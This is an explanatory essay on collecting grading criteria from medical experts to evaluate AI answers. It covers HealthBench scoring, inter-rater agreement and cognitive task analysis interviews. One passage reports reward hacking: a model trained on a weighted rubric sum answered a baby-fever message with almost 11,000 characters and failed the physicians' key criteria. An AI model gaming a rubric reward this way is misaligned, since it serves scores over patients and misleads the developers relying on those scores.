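# Eliciting criteria for judging AI outputs from several domain experts

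## What a rubric does and why experts are asked to write it

Language models now answer medical questions, draft contracts and mark essays, and most of that work has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot check whether a reply to a worried parent was any good. For tasks like these, developers have borrowed the rubric from schools. They list what a good answer should contain and grade every answer against the list. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the term to educational measurement and define a rubric, for language models, as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces.

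A criterion is one written requirement that an output either meets or fails, though some rubrics allow for degrees. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) quotes two that physicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025. An answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In specialised fields, developers often ask practitioners, usually several at once, for their criteria, a process called elicitation.

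People can also do the grading, but not at large volumes. Agnoli and colleagues had 41,180 criteria to check against Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, and their coders had no clinical training. They used a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge reads the question, the answer and a criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". This division of labour is the main economic argument for rubrics. Dixit and Hosseini (2026) point out in *Are We Grading Properly?* that physicians can write the criteria once and a model can then apply them at scale.

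### Scoring an answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much medicine to give their two-year-old, who has a fever. The message leaves out the child's weight, the name of the medicine and how long the fever has lasted. Six physicians write the criteria for grading answers: two paediatricians, two family doctors, an emergency physician and a doctor who staffs a telephone advice line. They do not write the answer themselves, and they will never see most of the answers their criteria grade. Their first draft has five criteria, and a judge applies them to two answers.

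| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties the dose to the child's weight, or asks for the weight | 10 | fail | pass |
| Asks which medicine and strength the parent has | 7 | pass | pass |
| Lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor now | 7 | pass | fail |
| Says how long to wait between doses | 4 | pass | fail |
| Suggests fluids and rest | 2 | pass | fail |

The usual score is a weighted average. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, multiply each verdict by the criterion's weight, add up the products, and divide by the total weight:

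score = (sum of weight × verdict) ÷ (sum of weights)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. "Pitfall" criteria get 0.9 and are worded positively, so an answer passes by avoiding the error. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

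Answer A earns 20 of 30 points (0.67), and Answer B earns 17 (0.57). Answer A scores higher even though it gives a dose without accounting for the child's weight, and the physicians assigned the most points to that criterion. Under a sum, passing enough minor criteria makes up for failing a major one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a real instance. After training on a weighted sum, a model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral to care should not be buried in verbose text. Summing remains the standard method, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026) still describes summing or averaging the judge's scores as the default.

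HealthBench uses a variant with penalties, in which each criterion carries from −10 to +10 points and only the positive ones count in the denominator. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, using an answer from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician had written that a patient with haemophilia was still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The assistant earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It did not tell the clinician to call for emergency help, so it missed 10 points and incurred a separate penalty of 10. It missed another 8 points because it gave no dose for the clotting factor. The total was −3 out of a possible 25, and HealthBench raises any negative result to zero.

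The penalty means that an omission can lower an answer's score twice, which brings the score closer to how a clinician might judge the answer. Correct details can still compensate for the omission, and a few more of them would bring the score back above zero.

### The same number as a check and as a target

People deciding whether to trust a system can use its rubric score as a measurement. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews it returned. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Because the rubrics have separate criteria, the score could be broken down into 54.2% on accuracy and only 21.6% on completeness, so the low total is due in large part to what the summaries left out. For some questions, physicians had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim and written a criterion against it. In that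 group, 22.2% of the Overviews made the claim. An answer loses no points for a harmful statement that no physician anticipated.

In training, the same number becomes a reward signal, which the model is trained to increase. In Gunjal and colleagues' set-up, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A judge scores them against that prompt's rubric, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Given the two fever answers above, the algorithm would push the model toward answer A.

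A flaw in the criteria therefore does more harm in training than in measurement. An auditor who reads answer A can see that 0.67 is an unreasonable grade and throw out the rubric. A training run uses the rubric to grade thousands of answers, usually with nobody reading them, and the model can become very good at meeting the physicians' written criteria even where they are flawed.

### HealthBench, the standard case

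HealthBench is the best-known attempt to collect criteria from experts on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares HealthBench's design with that of its own Chinese medical test. Models generated most of the HealthBench conversations. Others came from search queries or from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. The median conversation has 11 criteria.

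Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or global health, and each criterion to one of five axes, such as accuracy or communication quality. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. Physicians graded sample answers against these consensus criteria, and OpenAI compared their grades with those of its judge, the model GPT-4.1. The judge agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. Agnoli and colleagues found the same when they repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. This is reassuring about the judge, but it is measured against the physicians' agreement with one another, which may not be high.

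In the first results, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and its older GPT-4o scored 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI has since added a harder test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives a score of 63.4% on this test after adjusting for length. The adjustment is reasonable because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion.

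*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival method that derives criteria from published guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted each criterion without a transparent rationale. A reader cannot tell why one criterion should outrank another, and different physicians may have applied different standards. Dixit and Hosseini argue that a physician's authorship might guarantee that a criterion is clinically correct, but does not make it a good measuring instrument.

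Dixit and Hosseini tested this on HealthBench Professional, where many criteria bundle several requirements with wording such as "at least one of the following", so an answer with one item out of four gets full marks. They split these bundles into separate items, divided the points among them and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores moved by as much as 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, but the ranking of the six models did not change. On this evidence, the criteria are good enough for ranking models but less suited to measuring how good a model is, and oversight more often needs that measurement. The physicians may also have meant "at least one" literally, which only they could confirm.

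A model can, to some extent, write the criteria in place of experts. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics worked about as well in training as physicians' rubrics when the model writing them had a reference answer, and worse when it had none. This suggests that the expert's knowledge matters more than who writes the rubric. Companies still collect that knowledge in bulk. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses for the company, and describes their feedback as the raw material for rubrics.

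### What experts leave out

Physicians asked for criteria often can't say what they look for, or don't think to say it. The emergency physician in the fever case might read an answer, dislike it at once, and need several minutes to realize that it left out the question of whether the child was drinking. She asks every parent this question but would not have thought to list it as a criterion. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in an expert's judgments but that the expert does not or cannot put into words.

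It is hard to measure how much goes missing this way because nobody has written it down. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for gaps in HealthBench Professional, and by majority vote the models flagged 89.1% of conversations as lacking some criterion that the prompt implied. That number deserves caution because the five models often disagreed about which rubrics were at fault, and no clinician checked them.

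Zheng and colleagues used physicians' criteria to grade physicians. They asked hospital physicians to write answers for 285 cases, each with a list of 30 criteria, and an independent group of physicians graded the answers. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria. Physicians also did poorly on HealthBench Professional, where their written responses scored 43.7 even with unlimited time and internet access, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported in April 2026.

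Some of this gap must come from the format. Doctors do not normally write long chat messages to patients, and a busy one will leave out things that a checklist includes. But it is still odd that physicians fail two thirds of a test written by other physicians. A rubric records only the criteria they list when asked, which seem to be rather different from what they consider worth saying when somebody asks for help.

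Computer scientists met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions by following hand-written if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, used several hundred such rules. The rules had to come from specialists, mostly through long interviews that delayed the rest of the work. A specialist would confidently state a rule and then break it with the next real patient. Builders of these systems called the difficulty of getting rules from specialists the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

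*A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) dates knowledge acquisition as a distinct field to the 1970s and finds broad agreement on its three stages: eliciting material from the expert, sorting and interpreting it, and turning it into a usable representation. For the builders of expert systems, that representation had to be something a computer could run. Language models have made the last stage far easier, because a model acting as judge can apply a criterion written in plain English, without translation into code. Elicitation has not become easier, because the expert still has to notice what they know.

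### Where experts disagree, and how to measure it

Even experts who could articulate their criteria perfectly would write different lists. In the fever case, one of the family doctors insists that an answer give no dose until the parent has supplied the child's weight. The doctor from the advice line has heard what parents do when they get a question instead of an answer, and wants a usable dose range in the first reply. Both positions are defensible, but no answer can satisfy both. If both criteria go into the rubric at 10 points each, every answer loses 10 points, and the rubric no longer distinguishes between the two approaches.

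Physicians disagree even when the criteria are already fixed and they only have to apply them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that HealthBench's physicians passed 77.0% of what they graded and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The raw agreement of 77.5% overstates how closely their judgments match, because two people who both pass most answers will often agree by chance.

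Chance-corrected agreement removes the agreement that the pass rates alone would produce. The most common version for two raters is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers, each passes 77, and they agree on 80. If each had passed 77 at random, they would on average both pass 59.3% of the answers (0.77 × 0.77) and both fail 5.3% (0.23 × 0.23).

| Of 100 answers | Observed | Expected by chance |
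|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 67 | 59.3 |
| Both fail | 13 | 5.3 |
| One passes, one fails | 20 | 35.4 |

Chance alone would give them about 65% agreement (64.6% before rounding). Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa for these two physicians is a little under 0.5, which is much less reassuring than "80%". Researchers often call values in this range "moderate". Borgohain and Mariathas use that word for an almost identical result, when three language models sorted HealthBench criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. Observed agreement was 80%, agreement expected by chance was 65%, and kappa was about 0.43, using a version of the measure for more than two raters.

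Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate, so similar percentages of agreement can give quite different values. When Agnoli and colleagues compared an automated scorer of web pages with human coders, 84% agreement gave a kappa of 0.68. That agreement is only four points higher than the two physicians', but the figures imply that chance would have produced about 50% agreement, compared with 65% for the physicians. If two raters each pass 95% of answers and agree on 92%, chance accounts for 90.5% and kappa falls to about 0.16. The same could easily happen in the fever case with a criterion such as "uses plain language", which almost every answer from a current model would pass. The physicians would hardly ever differ on it, yet their kappa would be very low.

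## Interviewing experts with cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for uncovering tacit knowledge, such as the emergency physician's habit of asking whether the child is drinking. The interviewer asks about work the expert has done and searches the account for the cues the expert noticed, the decisions they made and their reasons.

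*Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) sorts the methods into three groups: analysing the tasks that experts usually perform, interviewing experts, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without asking them about it. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how clinicians make decisions and found that 73 collected data through interviews. The most common technique was the critical decision method, which 36 studies used.

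### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed this method in the 1980s, largely by interviewing fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire. In their account, an experienced commander recognizes a fire as a familiar type, which brings a typical response to mind, and rarely compares several options. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, point out that people who decide this way understandably struggle to explain the basis for their decisions. If the emergency physician also works this way, she has never had a reason to list the criteria that a rubric requires.

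The interviewer and the expert go through one real incident several times. Klein and MacGregor look for an incident in which a less experienced person might have failed. Most trained people can handle a routine problem, so an expert's account of one adds little to what the textbook covers. Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the past three months, although they found that people still remembered dramatic ones well a year or more later. They also look for errors, which can reveal a lot about how people use what they know.

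In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills many of the premature babies who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. She asked each nurse for three cases: one in which they suspected the disease and were right, one in which they suspected it and were wrong, and one in which they missed the early signs. Without the last two, she would have collected only successes.

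Once the expert has chosen an incident, they tell the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. The two of them then go back over it and build a timeline. Suppose the emergency physician chooses a feverish two-year-old whom she nearly sent home last month:

| Time | What happened | What she made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19:10 | The nurse records 39.1 °C. The mother gave paracetamol an hour ago | An ordinary viral fever |
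| 19:40 | The temperature is down to 38.2 °C. The boy sits quietly on his mother's lap | He is getting better and can go home |
| 19:45 | He lets her look in his ears without a protest | Something is wrong |
| 19:50 | The mother says he has refused his cup all day and last had a wet nappy before breakfast | He may be dehydrated, so she keeps him in |

The right-hand column matters most. Militello divided her nurses' stories at each point where the nurse's view of the baby changed. She found 117 of these points, an average of 3.8 per incident. These points are good places to ask questions because something must have prompted each change.

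In the next pass, called deepening, the interviewer goes through the timeline row by row and asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next and what else they could have done. Klein and MacGregor also ask how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where mistakes are most likely. At 19:45, the emergency physician noticed that the boy did not fight her, although two-year-olds nearly always do. She had expected him to perk up as his temperature fell. She thinks a junior doctor would have looked at the thermometer and discharged him. The question about juniors is useful because many experts have spent years correcting other people's mistakes and can describe them more easily than their own good habits.

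The interviewer finishes with what-if questions, which change a detail of the case. If the boy had been drinking normally, she would have sent him home with advice on the next dose. If he had been two months old, she would have wanted a doctor to examine him however much he was drinking. If the mother had phoned instead of coming in, she would have asked about drinking and wet nappies before she said anything about medicine. The first two answers show where her rule stops applying. The third question puts her in roughly the chatbot's position, because neither can see the child.

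These interviews are normally one to one. A chapter of the manual *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) warns that the more vocal expert can crowd out the other in a joint session, and recommends stopping after about two hours. Klein and MacGregor add that experts may be unwilling to contradict one another for professional reasons. In the fever case, that reluctance would hide the dispute over whether to give a dose before knowing the child's weight.

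### Applied cognitive task analysis and thinking aloud

The critical decision method takes skill and time, and one incident covers only a small part of a job. In 1998, Militello and Robert Hutton published a simpler toolkit called applied cognitive task analysis, which has three interviews. In the first, the expert breaks the job into a few broad steps and marks those that need judgment. In the second, the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through several typical features of expertise and asks for an example of each. In the third, the expert works through a simulated case and explains how they would assess it. The interviewer then lists the difficult judgments in a table, with the cues for each and the mistakes that novices make.

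Hoffman's manual includes a version of the knowledge audit, in which the interviewer asks, for instance, about a time when the expert's judgment contradicted what the equipment indicated, and a time when the expert noticed something others missed. The first question might lead the emergency physician to describe the same boy, whose thermometer reading was reassuring. The audit covers more of the job than a single incident can, but with less surrounding detail. It would suit a project with six physicians and only an hour with each.

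In thinking aloud, the expert says whatever comes to mind while doing a task, so they don't have to remember it later. The researcher does little except remind them to keep talking. An emergency physician can hardly do this in front of a worried mother, but the doctor from the telephone advice line could easily do it while typing a reply to the parent's message, which is almost exactly the chatbot's task. Swaby and colleagues count only four clinical studies that used thinking aloud as their CTA method, perhaps because so much clinical work happens in front of patients. The method's weakness is that experts who recognise a problem quickly may have nothing to say about how they did it. A doctor who sees at once that a message is worrying may say only "I'd get this one seen".

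### From an interview answer to a criterion

None of these interviews produces a criterion directly. Somebody has to turn the transcript into requirements that a judge can apply to text, and each rewording changes the meaning a little. The emergency physician's answer might go through these versions:

| Version | Wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Her own words | "He wasn't himself, and then it turned out he hadn't drunk all day" | Describes a child, not an answer |
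| First draft | Considers whether the child is dehydrated | "Give plenty of fluids" might pass |
| Second draft | Asks whether the child is drinking and when the child last had a wet nappy | Joins two requirements, and fails an answer that tells the parent to watch for both |
| Final version, first criterion | Asks whether the child is drinking, or says that refusing drinks is a reason to get medical help | |
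| Final version, second criterion | Asks about wet nappies, or says that far fewer than usual is a reason to get medical help | |

The "or" in the final version lets a warning count in place of a question, which is a medical decision. A parent may never reply to a chatbot's question, so a warning could be as good, but the analyst who drafts the criteria should not decide that alone. The physician has to read and agree to the wording. She should also notice that the new criteria overlap with an existing one on listing the signs that the child needs a doctor now, so an answer that lists "not drinking" would earn credit twice.

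The two final criteria leave out some of what she knows. Her suspicion began when the boy did not protest, and neither criterion mentions that. She could add one about whether the child is unusually quiet or limp, but a parent's answer is a poor substitute for seeing him herself. Klein's team had the same difficulty with paramedics who could recognize heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. The team collected the paramedics' cues and made a training video based on them, so learners could see the cues, which a rubric can only describe.

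Militello's study is a real case of the same conversion, and it went further than most. She counted which cues the nurses mentioned at each of four levels of concern. An increase in the baby's girth came up in 29% of the moments when nurses were least worried and in 44% at the third level. Discolouration of the abdomen appeared only at the higher levels. From these counts and the nurses' stories she built a framework with three groups of cues: early signs in the gut, signs of infection and late signs in the gut. It also has three rules for using them:

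- One or two early gut signs make an experienced nurse start to suspect the disease and watch for more.
- Two or more early gut signs together with signs of infection usually lead the nurse to notify a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- Any late gut sign means that the baby needs attention immediately.

Another nurse could check most of the cues, but one of the infection cues is the "look of the baby". The nurses evidently relied on it, and 90-minute interviews did not produce a more definite description. It would be useless as a criterion, because a judge could not tell whether an answer had dealt with it.

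The rules also show how cues combine. Nearly all the early signs have an innocent explanation when they occur alone but become alarming when several occur together. A weighted sum of separate criteria does not represent this well, since each criterion earns its points regardless of the others. If the rubric is for a single known message, the physician can apply the rule herself and write down only the result, such as "tells the parent to see a doctor today". If the criteria must cover many messages, the wording has to include the condition, as in "if the parent mentions both fever and refusal to drink, the answer tells them to get medical help today".

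Some knowledge is too local to transfer. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., planes would not take off until after lunch. The rule was good for that window in that city, so an interviewer who collects one like it has to ask what it stands in for, which here is the thickness of the fog. Physicians have local knowledge too, such as knowing that the nearest children's ward is twenty minutes away.

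### How much experts leave out

Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, measured how much of a procedure experts describe in a good interview. They filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure to open an airway through the front of the neck, and then used cognitive task analysis (CTA) to interview them about it. The researchers also conducted a CTA with three more surgeons and produced a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, then compared the teaching and the interviews with that list.

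| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average left out when teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Together, the surgeons taught about 40% of the list. They were best at saying what to do, but they explained how to do it for only 13% of the actions, and they were worst at teaching decisions. This is a problem for anyone collecting criteria, because listing actions is the easy part of writing a rubric, and the choice between them usually separates a good answer from a bad one.

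The CTA interview began with free recall, in which the surgeons described the procedure without prompting. They covered 44% of the steps (20 of 46), hardly more than when they taught it. The interviewer's prompts then raised coverage to 66% (31 steps). This was a substantial gain, but each surgeon still left out about a third of the steps, even though the interview was designed to find what they had missed.

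Interviewing several experts should close some of that gap. If three surgeons each covered 66% and their omissions were unrelated, together they would miss only about 4% of the list (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). The real figure is probably higher, because people who trained in the same way tend to take the same things for granted and so omit them. Some surgical teams therefore take their merged interview results to a Delphi panel for agreement.

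The study had only three surgeons, all at one university, and the 73% for decisions comes from a list of only five decisions. Swaby and colleagues write that experts may leave out up to 70% of the components of a task, but the source they cite is a study of cricothyrotomy teaching, so this general claim about experts seems to rest on very few people.

The other problem is that the gold standard came from CTA. It leaves out any step that no surgeon mentioned in an interview, so those steps can't be counted as missing. If the complete procedure had 60 steps, prompted coverage would be 52%, not 66%. The study gives good evidence that prompts recover more than free recall does, but it can't show how much they miss.

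Trials of surgical training offer some evidence that the knowledge recovered through cognitive task analysis (CTA) is worth having. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) covers 12 studies, with 327 participants in all, that tested teaching material based on CTA. In the pooled results, surgical trainees who used this material scored 1.36 standard deviations higher than conventionally trained ones on knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 higher on technical performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the average CTA-trained trainee would score higher than about 91% of the conventionally trained group on knowledge and about 98% on technical performance.

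Effects this large are rare in education, and there are reasons to discount them. Each figure comes from only four trials, whose results varied considerably. In one trial the CTA group had an interactive multimedia program while the control group had a printed manual, so the program itself may have helped. Only seven of the 12 studies described how they had done the CTA. The one trial that found no advantage in procedural knowledge was about cricothyrotomy, the procedure Sullivan and colleagues studied.

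The trials are only indirect evidence about rubrics, because they measured how well trainees learned to operate, and none measured how well anyone could tell a good operation from a bad one. Trainees can also use their own operating room experience to fill in what the material leaves vague. Two trials that used only medical students, who have much less of this experience, found no benefit in technical performance. A rubric criterion has to be complete enough for a judge that did not hear the physician explain it. The trials make it likely that CTA collects real and useful knowledge, but they did not test whether that knowledge is preserved when it is split into pass-or-fail statements.

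### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

All of these interviews assume that experts can report why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot. In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. They said they chose based on the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

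Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often work out what a sensible reason would be, much as an outsider would, and report that without looking inward at all. In the fever case, the emergency physician says that she kept the boy in because he was not drinking. Perhaps she had already decided to because of his stillness, and cites his not drinking because medical school taught her that it is a good reason.

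Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what they are asked and when. People who report their thoughts during a task, or just after it, draw on short-term memory, and their reports are generally accurate. People who have to explain why they did something, or to generalize across many occasions, have to infer the answer and may invent one. On this view, the researchers in the stockings experiment asked shoppers for something they had never had in mind.

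Their distinction is persuasive, and it supports thinking aloud, which was designed around it, more than it supports the critical decision method. Critical decision interviews take place weeks or months after the event, when the expert knows how the case ended. The timeline questions mostly cover what happened and what the expert saw, which people can often remember, but questions such as "Why did you keep him in?" and "What would a junior have missed?" call for theories. An analyst would do well to mark which parts of a transcript are memories and which are explanations, and to trust the explanations less.

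Klein and MacGregor concede part of the objection. They found it especially hard to elicit the cues behind fast, recognition-based decisions, because those cues were less accessible to consciousness. Cues were easier to collect when the expert had had time to deliberate. The interviews are therefore weakest for the snap judgments that an outsider would most like to understand.

Researchers who use the method have also defended it as reliable, because different analysts extract similar things from the same interviews. Militello had two people independently code a fifth of the points at which her nurses' views changed. Their kappas were 0.81 for the cues, 0.82 for the level of concern and 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did. Most of these values are good and well above the 0.44 for the two physicians in the earlier example. They show that the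 two coders understood the nurses in much the same way, but not that the nurses described their own thinking accurately. A second interview in which a nurse told the same story would not show that either, because people can repeat an invented reason consistently.

A better test is whether interviews reveal anything that experts could not have taken from a textbook. If Nisbett and Wilson's account applied fully, the nurses Militello interviewed should have repeated what the textbooks said. Instead, they separated early signs of the disease from late ones and watched the whole baby, whereas the nursing texts she checked listed the signs without separating them and concentrated on the abdomen. This is fairly strong evidence that the interviews captured knowledge learned on the job, although Militello did not test whether nurses who used her framework caught the disease any sooner.

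She also compared 14 highly experienced nurses with five less experienced ones and was surprised to find few differences in how they assessed babies. She suggests that the second group was not inexperienced enough, since all five had been nurses for at least two years. That may well be right, and it is hard to say more with only five people. But the two groups would also have looked alike if the interviews had collected only what any trained nurse considers a sensible answer.

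The dispute matters less for criteria than for psychology. A psychologist wants to know what caused the decision, but a rubric has to describe correctly what makes an answer good, so a reason that the physician made up afterwards can still be a good criterion. Other physicians and published guidelines can settle whether a child who refuses drinks needs medical help, whatever the physician was thinking at 19:45. The objection seriously weakens claims that a rubric is complete. If an invented reason replaces the true cue, nobody notices that the rubric has gained a respectable criterion but lost the one the expert relied on.

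### Doing the task and grading it

CTA was designed to find out how people do their own jobs, whereas a rubric is used to grade other people's work. Physicians' own answers earned low marks in Zheng and colleagues' test, which is one reason to doubt that doing a job and grading it are the same skill. Hoffman's manual, which adapts the ranks of medieval craft guilds, distinguishes experts, whose judgments are unusually accurate, from masters, who are also qualified to teach. Teaching experience may help with grading, since teachers spend much of their time judging other people's attempts. But it is no guarantee, because Sullivan and colleagues' surgeons left out more than half of the procedure while they were teaching.

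It is probably best to interview people whose work already resembles the task. A doctor on an advice line, for example, answers parents she cannot see and knows which instructions they misunderstand. Seniority is a weaker guide. Klein and MacGregor warn that institutions often equate expertise with rank or years of service, which do not always match performance. They also warn that the best-qualified people may be the least willing to talk.

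The people who receive the work are also worth interviewing. Hoffman's manual has a separate set of questions for "clients", such as the pilots who rely on a weather forecast. The questions cover when a forecast made a big difference and what information the clients needed but were never given. Parents could answer the same questions about advice on fever. Although they cannot judge whether a dose is safe, they can report whether they could find it when reading the reply at three in the morning.

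Very little CTA research deals with judging finished work, even work by people. Only three of the 80 clinical studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed aimed to identify the critical steps of a procedure for teaching and assessment. Neither Militello nor any of the surgical studies used CTA to write criteria for an AI's output. The nearest case is *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which started from CTA results for three scientific tasks, including genome annotation. It scored each task against a rubric to decide whether AI should do it alone, support a person or work back and forth with one. The criteria came from published research rather than the interviews, and they were used to grade tasks rather than answers. Using CTA to write rubrics for language models is therefore an extrapolation. It is a reasonable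 one, given how much the interviews add to an unprompted list, but they can be expected to miss mistakes that people don't make, because experts learn from the ones people do make. The emergency physician, for example, has seen junior doctors trust a thermometer but has never seen one give a parent 11,000 characters of advice, so no case from her past would lead her to ask for a short answer.

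## Letting experts revise criteria after seeing outputs

If the emergency physician saw the 11,000-character reply, she would probably ask for a shorter one. Developers can therefore treat the list of criteria from the interviews as a draft and have experts revise it while grading real outputs.

The expert grades a sample of outputs against the draft criteria, compares those grades with the judge's, rewords the criteria that caused the differences, and repeats the process. For example, the emergency physician and the judge might both grade 20 answers about fever on the criterion "Lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor now".

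| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physician passes | 9 | 1 |
| Physician fails | 6 | 4 |

She and the judge agree on 13 of the 20 answers, for a kappa of only 0.30. She rereads the six answers she failed and the judge passed. All six list the signs, but only after long passages on fluids and thermometers, and she doubts that a frightened parent would read that far. Under the draft criterion, an answer passed if it listed the signs, but she had been grading whether a parent would find them. She adds "before any advice on care at home" to the criterion. The judge regrades the same answers and agrees with her on 18, for a kappa of 0.80.

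The answer that she passed and the judge failed does list the signs, but the judge overlooked them. The criterion is sound, and rewording it to suit the judge's mistake would make the rubric worse, so she leaves it alone. If a disagreement comes from her own mistake, she should correct her grade.

Language models can do some of the rewording. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a model revises the rubric using experts' margin comments on a text. It looks for criteria that are too broad, redundant or unclear about when they apply, and for concerns that the rubric misses. A human editor could use the same checklist. *Rubricon* (2026) automates more of the work by testing draft rubrics on sample answers, but still recommends that experts review the result.

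### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's criteria caused by seeing the outputs they are grading. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers build automatic checks. A language model proposes criteria, the user edits them, and the model writes several versions of each check, either as code or as instructions to a judge. While the model writes these, the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the version of each check that best matches the user's marks.

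Nine people who had built products with language models tried the program for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a model had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Only two participants chose to grade some outputs before they settled on criteria. Both found this useful, and one of the others said afterwards that the program should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

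Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people required the listed names to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how often exceptions occurred, they wanted to pass outputs in which most names were proper nouns.

Grading also exposed ambiguities in the criteria. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted "#Nike" left out of the list entirely, while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it matched only the second person's grades. When Shankar and colleagues asked all nine whether the finished checks matched their grades, the median rating was 4 out of 7. Many had still been unsure of their criteria while grading.

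Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They doubt that more time would have solved the problem, since the criteria changed in response to particular outputs and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they read more students' work. The sessions were too short to show whether the criteria eventually stop changing.

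The participants were also software professionals working on a task with no professional standards. The same is true of the eight practitioners in Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, who wrote criteria for news headlines. One struggled to write them before seeing any headlines, and another found it hard to decide "what it means for a title to be good". A physician who has treated feverish children for 20 years starts with firmer views and might change them less.

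### What experts, lay users and models each notice

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) studied ten experts with professional standards (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers) and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Everyone worked through three scenarios in their field, such as advice on diet for a woman with Crohn's disease. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and adding or changing criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

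The table gives the average number of criteria per participant for some of the nutrition topics. The second figure in each pair counts only criteria that participants added or changed after reading the answers, so a lower second figure does not mean that they abandoned earlier criteria.

| Topic | Dietitians | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
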